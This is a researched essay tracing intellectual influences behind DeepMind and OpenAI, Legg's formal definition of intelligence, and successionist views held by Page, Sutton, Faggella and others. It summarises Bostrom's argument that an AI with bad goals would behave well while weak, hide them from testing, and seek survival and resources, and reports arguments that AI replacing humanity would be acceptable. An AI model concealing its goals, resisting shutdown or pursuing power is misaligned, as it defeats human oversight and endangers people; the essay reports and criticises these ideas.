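Three men founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as humans across most tasks. Demis Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had designed video games, Shane Legg was a mathematician working on theories of machine intelligence, and Mustafa Suleyman had worked in activism and public policy. Google bought the company for $650 million in January 2014. Hassabis ran it until August 2026, when he became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

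Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded. That help would have been access to Peter Thiel's money, which didn't depend on anyone at DeepMind believing what Yudkowsky wrote. Yudkowsky may also have influenced the company through persuasion, by changing Legg's mind about superintelligence a decade before DeepMind existed.

### What Legg heard in New York

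Legg, a New Zealander, was working in New York at the end of the 1990s for Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was trying to build a thinking machine. In 2000 Yudkowsky gave a talk there. Legg has credited that talk with making him take superintelligence seriously, but the only evidence of its effect is his own account, given many years later.

A message from October 2000 supports part of the story. Replying to a post on the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted his backer Brian Atkins on who was thinking about making AI friendly. Atkins had written that Yudkowsky "is working on Ben Goertzel of webmind.com", which seems to mean that he was trying to win Goertzel over. So Yudkowsky was in touch with Legg's employer that year, although the exchange mentions neither Legg nor a talk at the company.

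In 2000, Yudkowsky was giving talks about Friendly AI. Marvin Minsky had recently heard him speak on it at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, and had come up with the example of a machine that is asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture and wipes everyone out in the process. Yudkowsky thought Minsky hadn't "gotten very far". But Yudkowsky had barely begun to change his own mind, and he still wanted to build superintelligence quickly. Legg may well have come away with a stronger sense of how capable machines could become than of how dangerous they could be.

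Legg has traced a closely related belief to another source, Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In 2011 he told LessWrong that there was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He later told TIME, for a 2023 profile, that he had first made this forecast more than two decades earlier, as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's book. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kurzweil dates the book to 1999 and says it predicted that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029. The two dates are only a year apart, which is better evidence of borrowing than a general expectation that machines will get clever. TIME also reports that Legg went back to university because he took the forecast seriously, which would mean that Kurzweil's book started his research career.

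The two recollections can both be right. Kurzweil's book could have given Legg a date for human-level machines, and Yudkowsky's talk could have persuaded him to think hard about what would happen after that date. But the book, which came out before the talk, also described machines overtaking people, so Yudkowsky may only have reinforced an idea that Legg had already met. Legg was also working for a man who was trying to build a thinking machine. People who take such jobs are probably more open than most to the idea that one is possible, and this kind of hidden trait makes influence hard to separate from selection.

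### Legg's thesis

Legg's technical ideas have a clearer origin, which has little to do with Yudkowsky. In 1997, three years before the talk, Legg wrote a report at the University of Auckland on Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction that uses every computable explanation of the data so far and gives more weight to simpler ones. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research (IDSIA) in Lugano, Switzerland, extended the theory from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, uses Solomonoff's method to predict the consequences of its actions and chooses those with the greatest expected reward.

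Legg began a doctorate at IDSIA in 2003. TIME describes Hutter as his supervisor, while USI's *Shane Legg is among the TIME 100 most influential people in AI* (2023), from the university that awarded the degree, says he earned it with Jürgen Schmidhuber. Both men worked at IDSIA. With Hutter, Legg turned the theory into a definition of intelligence. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

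where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in an environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that environment, so simple environments count for more. One that needs 3 bits gets a weight of 1/8, and one that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024. An agent therefore scores highly by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, but nobody can build it, because no program can compute K for every environment.

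This let Legg define exactly what it would mean for a machine to be more intelligent than a human, without referring to human brains or tests. It also left the machine's goals open, since the score measures success at whatever goal the environment sets. At the end of his 2008 thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", Legg wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that people should prepare before such machines looked imminent.

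The Singularity Institute gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his thesis. The prize is good evidence of a connection but weak evidence that the institute persuaded him, because he had already done the work. The institute chose to reward a researcher who had reached conclusions close to its own. The prize also didn't bring Legg into agreement with the institute, since he was arguing with Yudkowsky that same year about whether to solve safety first.

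Legg did share the fear. In the 2011 LessWrong interview he called AI his number one risk for the century, and he put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 50 per cent when asked. But he thought the right response was to build the machines and make them safe along the way. In 2023 he told TIME there was a 70 per cent chance that he and others would solve the safety problem by 2028, and complained that many pessimists had not updated their views as the technology changed.

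The claim that Yudkowsky persuaded Legg to take superintelligence seriously is *probable*. The contact came first, and Legg acknowledges the influence. The claim is not documented, because no record shows what Legg thought about superintelligence just before the talk, and because he also credits Kurzweil. A letter or diary from 2000 could settle the question. The bigger claim that Yudkowsky's ideas are the reason Legg set out to build AGI is *resemblance only*. Kurzweil, Goertzel and Hutter are each at least as likely to be the reason, and Legg was studying the underlying mathematics before he heard Yudkowsky speak.

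Legg's views mattered at DeepMind partly because he used them to screen job applicants. He told TIME that he would talk to them about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, and watch how they reacted, since many people found the subject "completely bonkers". He also persuaded people, including Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, who said that conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future. By 2023, an internal group he had started for people interested in AGI had about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the company.

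### Hassabis needed no convincing

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher and Hassabis had just finished a doctorate on memory and imagination. In a talk in London around that time, Legg sketched how AGI might arrive in the early 2020s. He assumed that by then desktop computers would be far more powerful, and researchers would have good algorithms for deep networks and understand how the brain learns from reward. A neuroscientist interested in AI could work on two of these problems, so the two men had a good deal to discuss apart from Extropian ideas.

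Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis at length for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that Hassabis had been determined to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Mallaby traces this conviction to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's 1979 book on minds and formal systems. Hassabis read it in his late teens and concluded that computers would one day be able to do whatever brains do. He also strongly identified with the hero of the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy who saves humanity from aliens, but he didn't read it until he was around 30.

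The claim that rationalists gave Hassabis the ambition to build AGI is *contradicted*. The best evidence is his early career. He programmed simulated characters for commercial games as a teenager, founded a studio in 1998 that tried to simulate an entire country of them, and went to study the brain when the studio failed. When Hassabis was 17, Yudkowsky was about 14 and had not yet written anything about superintelligence. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) also quotes a farewell memo in which Hassabis wrote, "I've been working towards AGI my whole life". The memo is close to useless as evidence, because founders often tidy up their pasts and he would have had reason to write this whether or not it was true.

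He lacked money and people who would take him seriously. The blog Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine* describes Legg as his link to a new scene that included Kurzweil, Hutter and Yudkowsky. The scene also had a wealthy patron.

### Thiel, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Summit

Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. He met Yudkowsky in 2005 at a dinner held by the Foresight Institute, which had also held the gathering where Minsky heard Yudkowsky five years earlier. By February 2006 Thiel was on the Singularity Institute's board of advisers, and he became one of its main donors. The institute, now called MIRI, has published a list of its largest contributors that puts the Thiel Foundation's gifts at about $1.6 million in total. This was a large sum for an institute with a handful of staff, but less than Thiel's venture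 firm, Founders Fund, would put into DeepMind in a single round.

In 2006 Thiel, Kurzweil and the institute started the Singularity Summit, a public conference first held at Stanford University. It ran every year until 2012. Kurzweil expected the singularity to turn out broadly well, but the speakers disagreed about nearly everything except that the subject deserved discussion. The event brought the institute publicity and donors. Researchers who wanted to build AGI could hardly mention it to most academics without embarrassment, and the summit was one of the few places where a rich investor might be in the audience because of an interest in AGI.

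Thiel and Yudkowsky did not stay allies. The journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote the Altman biography *The Optimist* (2025), reports that in November 2023 Thiel warned Altman over dinner that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's staff to believe in AI risk. By then, Thiel evidently saw Yudkowsky's ability to persuade people as a danger to the company.

### August 2010

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. They left with a way to reach Thiel, but the three main accounts emphasise different parts of what happened.

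The earliest version comes from Cade Metz, who told the story in *Genius Makers* (2021) and again in the New York Times in 2023. In his version, Hassabis used chess to get Thiel's interest. Hassabis had once been among the best players of his age in the world, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he told the Times, as Business Insider reports. At Thiel's house he remarked that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same nominal value. Thiel invited him to come back the next day with his co-founders and pitch, and later invested about $2.25 million. Yudkowsky has a smaller part in this version. A passage on LittleSis, a website that tracks connections between powerful people, likewise names him as the host of the Thiel-funded conference where Hassabis met Thiel, and doesn't mention a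 personal introduction.

Mallaby gives the introduction more weight. In his account, as the Millicosm *Book Review* retells it, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. But Mallaby thinks the enthusiasm of Thiel's partner Luke Nosek got the investment approved. Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was interested but kept the company "at arm's length", while Nosek, who had made Founders Fund's early bet on SpaceX and was looking for the next Elon Musk, was completely taken with Hassabis. The other partners balked at backing a company in London, and Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings.

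Hagey also writes that Yudkowsky made the introduction. Her subject is Altman, and she gets to DeepMind through Thiel's support for Yudkowsky, so the rationalists are much more central to her account than to Metz's.

These accounts are mostly compatible. An introduction could have got Hassabis a minute with Thiel, the chess could have got him a proper meeting, and Nosek could have got him the money. The amounts differ slightly. Mallaby said in conversation that it was $2 million for half of a company valued at $4 million. Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future*, which draws on his book, gives $2.3 million in December 2010 for nearly half. Metz's figure falls between the two.

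The three books aren't three independent sources, because Metz and Mallaby both interviewed Hassabis and may be repeating him where they agree. The Summit itself is stronger evidence. The institute ran it, Thiel helped pay for it, and both founders were on the programme. Even if someone other than Yudkowsky had introduced them to Thiel, they would have been there because of his organisation. The claim that Yudkowsky's circle gave DeepMind's founders access to Thiel is therefore *documented*, but his personal introduction is only *probable* because it rests on people's memories of a party.

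Access to Thiel is a separate question from what Thiel believed. Yudkowsky's institute had been telling him for four years that AGI was coming, which may have made him more willing to listen to Hassabis. But a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on LessWrong says he was comfortable with the investment partly because it was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he no longer wanted to invest more because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. If he had invested because he feared or longed for superintelligence, he would have had more reason to stay as it came closer.

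### Would DeepMind have found the money anyway?

Hassabis had at least one investor with no known connection to the rationalists. David Gammon, a British angel investor, said he would back the company only if Hassabis and Suleyman came to his home and pitched it to his wife and three sons as well. The family voted unanimously to invest. According to Blockworks, Hassabis later told Mallaby that he couldn't have got DeepMind off the ground without Gammon.

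The founders' willingness to go through with this suggests how few choices they had. Mallaby writes that in 2010 "there was no other capital available". That can't be literally true, given Gammon's money, but it fairly describes the market for a company with no product and no plan for one. LittleSis lists other backers, including the technology entrepreneur Scott Banister, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures and Musk. Most of the prominent backers joined after the company was founded. Musk met Hassabis in 2012, and Horizons became important in the last round before the sale to Google.

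Hassabis might have reached Thiel without the Summit, though that doesn't cancel its influence. He had been planning his approach for a year, since about the time he met Legg, and he was too determined to give up because one conference was closed to him. Mallaby told Ferriss that Hassabis would have been happy to build AGI at a university if he could have. So without the Summit there would very likely still have been a Hassabis project, perhaps a research group or a smaller company funded by angel investors. It is harder to believe that it would have hired as quickly or had a result to show Google by 2013.

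Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, invested in DeepMind through his investment fund, which joined the second and third funding rounds. He is sometimes listed beside Thiel as a first-round investor, but he has corrected this in a forum comment. His fund ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, which would have been worth around $6.5 million at Google's price.

Tallinn is nevertheless the clearest case of persuasion among the investors. In a phone call in May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) both edited for publication, he said the Singularity Institute was the first group to bring the problem of Friendly AI to his attention. He considered this by far its most important contribution, and added that the AI developers he spoke to weren't necessarily aware of the problem. He was speaking at the time, to a sceptic who was questioning him about the institute's value,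 and his later funding of safety work and early investment in Anthropic are consistent with what he said. The claim that the institute persuaded Tallinn to worry about AI is *documented*. But he invested in DeepMind after it was founded, so his money helped the company to grow and had no part in creating it.

Thiel's firm did help create DeepMind, but it became less reliable as the sums grew. Other partners at Founders Fund kept asking what the product would be, which Hassabis took as proof that they didn't understand AGI. In 2013, when he was trying to raise $65 million, the firm backed out of leading the round at the last minute. Blockworks describes this as breaking a promise to invest $10 million, whereas Mallaby told Ferriss that the firm still put some money in. DeepMind nearly missed payroll, and Hassabis, tired of explaining himself to investors, began to take Google's overture seriously.

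## Which AI leaders accept that machines may replace humans, and where did they get the idea?

Larry Page, who was running Google when it bought DeepMind, is reputed to be the most powerful supporter of machines succeeding humans. That reputation rests mainly on an argument at a party, where he called Elon Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone biased in favour of his own species. On 28 April 2026, Musk told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because of that insult, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

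### What Page said

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had dinner with Page that night and then watched the argument, published the earliest account. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a crowd of bystanders that kept growing into the small hours. Two more versions appeared in 2023, one in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Time excerpted as *The control key* (2023), and one in a New York Times article, which IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans* summarises. Musk's testimony came last, and Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026) quotes it more fully than Roytburg does.

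| Account | Time and place | What Page argued |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Summer 2015, beside a pool, at a party Musk gave in Napa Valley | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and will almost certainly turn out well if people leave it free |
| *The control key* | Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa Valley | Machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution, and consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable |
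| New York Times, in part through IBTimes UK | Musk's 44th birthday in 2015, a three-day party at a Napa resort | Humans will merge with machines, and the best of many competing kinds of intelligence will win |
| Musk's testimony, in Roytburg and Dawn | A meeting in 2015 | AI will bring utopia, and it would be fine for AI to wipe out humans so long as AI survived |

The year matters because Isaacson and Musk use the quarrel to explain different events. Isaacson uses it to explain why Musk was dismayed, at the end of 2013, to hear that Google wanted to buy DeepMind, while Musk used it in his testimony to explain why he co-founded OpenAI in December 2015. The later date is more likely for the argument that Tegmark saw. Musk and Page were also still on good terms in 2014, when Page, according to Fortune (2023), said he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. They may well have argued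 about this more than once, since Isaacson describes Musk raising the subject almost obsessively in late-night conversations at Page's house.

The accounts agree on the insult but differ on what Page thought would happen to people. In Tegmark's version, Page was an optimist who worried that "AI paranoia" would delay the digital utopia or lead to a military takeover of AI. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about, but Tegmark doesn't report Page saying he wouldn't mind if it did. Only Musk claims that Page would accept human extinction, and he said so about eleven years after the event. His claim also fits badly with Page's comment in 2014 that Musk's plan to go to Mars and "back up humanity" was a worthy goal.

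The accounts also differ on how much consciousness mattered to Page. In Isaacson's version, Page argued that a conscious machine would be worth as much as a conscious human. Tegmark recalls Page saying over dinner that whether machines would necessarily be conscious was a red herring.

Even under oath, Musk had a motive to portray Page harshly, because he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to believe that he had started OpenAI to protect humanity from people like Page. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead counsel, implied in cross-examination that Musk's fears about safety grew whenever somebody else was in control, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

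But Musk can't have invented the quarrel for the lawsuit, because Tegmark published his account seven years before Musk sued. Tegmark is not neutral, since Musk had pledged money in January 2015 to a research programme at Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. The New York Times version is less clearly independent, because it spells the insult "specieist", as Tegmark had, and may have taken the word from his book.

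The testimony is good evidence that Page used the word, because an eyewitness supports it. It is also good evidence that Musk resented the word, but poor evidence that Page would be content for everyone to die. Page has apparently never publicly given his own account.

### Where Page could have met the idea

Tegmark puts Page's view in a tradition that Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* inspired and Ray Kurzweil continued. He is grouping people by belief and doesn't report that Page read either man. Page's remarks match Moravec's claim that machines would be humanity's natural heirs. But Page arrived at Stanford as a graduate student in 1995, long after Moravec had left, and there is no known record of contact between them or of Page discussing the book. The evidence that Page got the idea from Moravec is *resemblance only*.

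Kurzweil is a better candidate. Google hired him as a director of engineering in December 2012, and by Kurzweil's account, Page recruited him personally after reading a draft of his latest book. They were therefore in contact before the quarrel, whichever date is right. The New York Times also attributes to Page the forecast that humans will merge with machines, which is Kurzweil's best-known doctrine. But Page had told an interviewer in 2000 that artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google, so he may have hired Kurzweil because they already agreed. Nothing shows what Page thought about succession before they met, so Kurzweil's influence on that belief is also rated *resemblance only*. The rating could rise to *probable* if Page, or somebody who knew him then, described a change of mind.

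In 2008, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis also founded Singularity University, a training programme for executives and entrepreneurs, near Google's headquarters. Google was an early sponsor. Sponsors usually support projects they already like, so this route also counts as *resemblance only*, and it is weaker evidence than the hiring.

The insult could also have come from animal ethics. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to condemn the way people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Page could have picked up the word from anyone interested in the subject and applied it to machines himself.

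### Richard Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton has argued for succession far more openly. He is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to create reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to obtain reward. He also led DeepMind's laboratory in Edmonton from 2017 until it closed in 2023. Tegmark heard him give a "passionate defense" of Page's position at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and OpenAI's future chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, all attended, so the people who would run the leading laboratories had a chance to hear the case for succession from an eminent colleague before OpenAI existed.

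In a 2023 talk recorded for the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Sutton told his audience to prepare for succession and not fear it. He quoted Moravec's advice that people should give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". In September 2025 he restated his case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, as an argument in four parts:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
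2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

He concluded that succession to either AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. Including augmented humans makes the prediction broader, because it would come true even if people like us became the superintelligence.

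Many people who fear AI could accept most of this. Patel said he agreed with all four parts, and the first resembles Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that bans would only let somebody else get there first. But preventing succession wouldn't require consensus about how to run the world. An agreement among the few states and companies able to build such systems might be enough, though it would be hard to reach. The fourth premise is also doubtful as a general rule, because although humans gained power over other animals largely by being cleverer, the cleverest humans seldom run countries.

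Sutton admits that some outcomes of succession could be bad, but he gives reasons to welcome it that don't depend on its being inevitable. He says that understanding intelligence would complete something people have attempted for thousands of years and begin one of the great stages of the universe. In the earlier stages, dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life, which copies itself without understanding how it works. Designed minds would understand themselves and could design others. It seems to Sutton that people can choose whether to treat these minds as offspring and feel proud, or as strangers and feel horrified.

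Patel answered that kinship is little reassurance, because Nazis were human too and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much control over nuclear weapons or governments. He called the present state of the world "pretty bad" and said humans should not feel entitled just because they were here first. Patel pointed out that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have wanted to know what the Bolsheviks planned. He suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to give it, but accepted that children benefit from general principles.

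He also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his first premise. If humanity has no way to decide anything together, it cannot consent to succession, and succession will be imposed on the people who object.

Sutton has kept making the case in public. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he gave another talk that month in which he blamed fear of AI partly on politics and recommended "decentralized cooperation" in place of a common purpose. In *The future of AI* (2026), prepared for a lecture in Los Angeles, he wrote that people should embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a talk in which he said that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that some might be better thought of as citizens than tools.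 He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

### Why should intelligence decide who survives?

The main objection to succession is that greater intelligence doesn't entitle anyone to replace others, just as a gifted child has no claim on an ordinary child's life. An October 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length, calls the successionists' view a version of "might makes right".

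Sutton responds by asking what entitles humans to stay in charge. He told the newspaper that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, that most species die out eventually, and that it would be OK for AI to wipe out humanity if people were really holding the universe back. His answer depends heavily on that condition, but he doesn't explain how anyone could tell whether the universe was better off.

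Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organises meetings on the subject, bases his case less on intelligence than on consciousness. He told a symposium in New York that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, like a flame, and that humanity is the torch now carrying it. If AI could carry the flame further, and have experiences of bliss and kinds of moral value that people can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. Musk used nearly the same image to argue the opposite to Page. In Isaacson's account, he called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should let go out.

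Faggella's argument depends on machines being conscious, because otherwise what he wants to preserve would end with humans. Even if a digital mind matters as much as a human one, it would be wrong to mistreat it, but it doesn't follow that it may take the human's place. Opponents of speciesism argue that a pig's lesser intelligence doesn't give people the right to do what they like with it. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would have no right to do what it likes with people, so Page's accusation of speciesism is a poor argument for succession.

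To argue from the equality of humans and machines to replacement, a successionist has to add up value across the universe and hold that a larger total justifies the loss of people alive now. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) rejects this reasoning because, in the reporter's view, value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to themselves. A successionist could answer that the machines would be valuable to themselves too, and that there could be far more of them. That reply works only if the interests of minds that don't yet exist can outweigh the lives of people alive now.

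### Schmidhuber, de Garis and the "worthy successor"

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who worked at the Swiss institute where Legg took his doctorate, is as cheerful as Sutton but expects less conflict. He has told interviewers that humans are a stepping stone on the universe's path to greater complexity. He expects the most advanced machines to move into space, where most of the energy and materials are, and to lose interest in people, much as people have little interest in ants.

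Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains in Japan in the 1990s, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would split between "Cosmists", who want to build godlike machines, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He thought a war between the two groups could kill billions of people later this century. He therefore rejected the successionist idea that humans will hand over gracefully to machines, but he still sided with the Cosmists, though with some unease.

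Faggella has brought sympathisers together. He argues that the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and wise that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. One of his symposia took place in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the guests as AI researchers, philosophers and technologists. At another, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, Vox's reporter found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American government policy on AI.

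The reporter could name only the keynote speakers, so nobody can check how senior the other guests were or what they thought. Not everyone who attended wanted machines to replace humans. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the room that he wanted AI to remain a tool for people. Of those who went for drinks afterwards, some hoped to merge with machines and others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. One researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in it.

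### How common is the belief?

Vox concludes that succession is "not a fringe view", but Faggella's remark to Carson suggests otherwise. He said this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, gave an interview in spring 2025 to Vox's podcast The Gray Area, published as *Will AI become God?* (2025). In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, he described a recent lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby". They thought having one would infect them with a "mind virus" that made them loyal to their child when they ought to be loyal to the AI of the future.

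Lanier had mentioned the same idea in the New Yorker in March 2025, and that October the Wall Street Journal quoted him calling it a staple of conversation among AI researchers at dinners and parties. All three publications rely on Lanier alone, and he doesn't name the scientists. He has also criticised this way of thinking for years. *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) described a rich and influential subculture that expected computers to take over from people. He may notice such remarks more than others do, and people who know his views may enjoy provoking him.

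He told the Wall Street Journal that few people hold the belief, but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The newspaper's essay also calls it a niche position. The guest on a podcast summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi argues that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could affect the whole of civilisation.

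No published survey appears to measure how many AI researchers would accept machines replacing humans. For the largest survey on the future of AI, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but not whether they would accept that outcome. A useful survey would have to separate people who expect machines to take over from those who would welcome it, and people who hope to become part machine from those who would accept extinction.

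The heads of the leading AI companies don't openly campaign for machines to replace humans. Sam Altman came closest to the question in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge". He wrote that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or merge with it, and he preferred merging. Altman probably got the phrase from Elon Musk, who had used the boot loader image in 2014 and had since co-founded OpenAI with him.

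### Who got it from Moravec?

Sutton is the AI leader whose view can be traced most clearly to an earlier writer. It is *documented* that Moravec gave him words for the view, because Sutton quoted them in public. It is also *probable* that Moravec helped persuade him to see the machines as offspring, because Moravec's book came first and the passage Sutton quoted makes the same argument he does for feeling pride instead of horror. But anyone who expects rapid progress and doubts that governments can cooperate could reach the four premises independently.

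Schmidhuber seems more likely to have developed his ideas independently. He says that as a teenager in the 1970s he already wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself. He recalled this much later, and he is famous for disputes over credit in AI, but his 1987 thesis on programs that improve their own learning is evidence of the ambition from before Moravec's *Mind Children* appeared in 1988. The claim that the book gave him this ambition is therefore *contradicted*. His belief that humans are only an intermediate stage is harder to date, and any debt to Moravec there is *resemblance only*.

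De Garis published a paper in 1990 on the moral dilemmas of the "ultra intelligent machine". The phrase is I. J. Good's, so de Garis probably got it from him, directly or through somebody else. The only evidence that Moravec influenced de Garis is that their ideas are similar.

The newest believers' sources are the hardest to trace. By 2025, Faggella and the scientists at Lanier's lunch could have found the idea in Moravec, Kurzweil, Sutton, or many novels and podcasts. The Irish Times columnist writes that the scientists' views are "clearly derived" from Nick Land, but doesn't show how Land's ideas reached them, so that claim too is *resemblance only*. Preferring an AI to a baby is, if anything, closer to Moravec, who called such machines our "mind children". But the scientists may never have heard of him, and people can easily think of something they are making as their child without reading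 Moravec.

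## Did fear of AI lead to the founding of OpenAI?

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as its co-chairs. Both had said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. The usual explanation for why they set out to build it anyway is that they feared what would happen if somebody else built it first. Unusually, much of the evidence was written at the time. Altman blogged about AI while his views were changing, and Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' emails public.

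### Musk's fear came before the book

In 2012 Musk showed Demis Hassabis of DeepMind round SpaceX's rocket factory. In Walter Isaacson's biography, Musk said a Mars colony could preserve human consciousness if war or an asteroid ruined the Earth, and Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of dangers. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and he later invested $5 million in the company to monitor its work. In Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair account, Musk raised the danger himself. When Hassabis said he was working on superintelligence, Musk replied that this was one reason to colonise Mars, and Hassabis said the AI would follow people there.

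No known record shows Musk worrying about AI before 2012. By the end of 2013, according to Isaacson, he was trying to buy DeepMind to keep it away from Google, and in June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in the company to watch it, not to make money. The claim that Hassabis persuaded him to take the danger seriously is therefore *probable*, though if Dowd is right, Hassabis only reinforced a worry that Musk already had. The claim that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave Musk his fear is *contradicted*, because the book came out later, in July 2014.

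### What Bostrom argued

*Superintelligence* gave academic form to arguments that Yudkowsky and others had been making online for years. Bostrom first asks how quickly a machine could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He puts the answer as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the machine does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, and intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Nobody knew how recalcitrance would change, but Bostrom thought that if there was a takeoff at all,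 it would probably be explosive.

The project in front might then gain such a lead that nobody could stop it. Its machine's behavior would depend on the machine's goals, and Bostrom held, as he had in 1998, that intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones. Whatever its goal, a machine could usually achieve it better by staying in operation and acquiring resources, including some that people are using. Testing might not reveal bad goals, because a machine that had them would have reason to behave well while it was weak. So its makers would have to work out how to give it the right values before it became strong. Bostrom also worried that rival projects would skimp on this work to win, and he wanted them to collaborate.

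### What Altman took from it

Five months before the book appeared, Altman wrote a short blog post called "AI". He was about to take over Y Combinator, a firm that invests in very young companies. He thought AGI probably wouldn't work, but that if it did, it would be the biggest development in technology ever. He wondered how a machine could come to want anything. The best outcome he could think of was that computers would become very good at doing things and people very good at thinking.

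A year later, Altman was frightened. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence "is probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. In a second post, he called on governments to regulate the technology. *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces both posts.

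| Step in Bostrom's argument | Altman's posts |
|---|---|
| Machines will probably surpass humans one day | Present. He calls it very likely, though "probably still decades away" |
| The final stage could be sudden | Half present. Progress might "go vertical", or be so gradual that people barely notice |
| Intelligence does not determine goals | Assumed without argument. The machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" |
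| Most goals give a machine reason to survive and take resources | Present, almost complete |
| The leading project might become unstoppable | A hint. What happens with the first such machine will be "very important" |
| A weak machine may behave well until it is strong | Absent |
| Nobody knows how to give a machine the right values | Half present. He proposes a rule against harming humanity and admits that nobody knows how to implement it |
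| Rivals will cut corners on safety | Absent. Regulation should slow "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys" |

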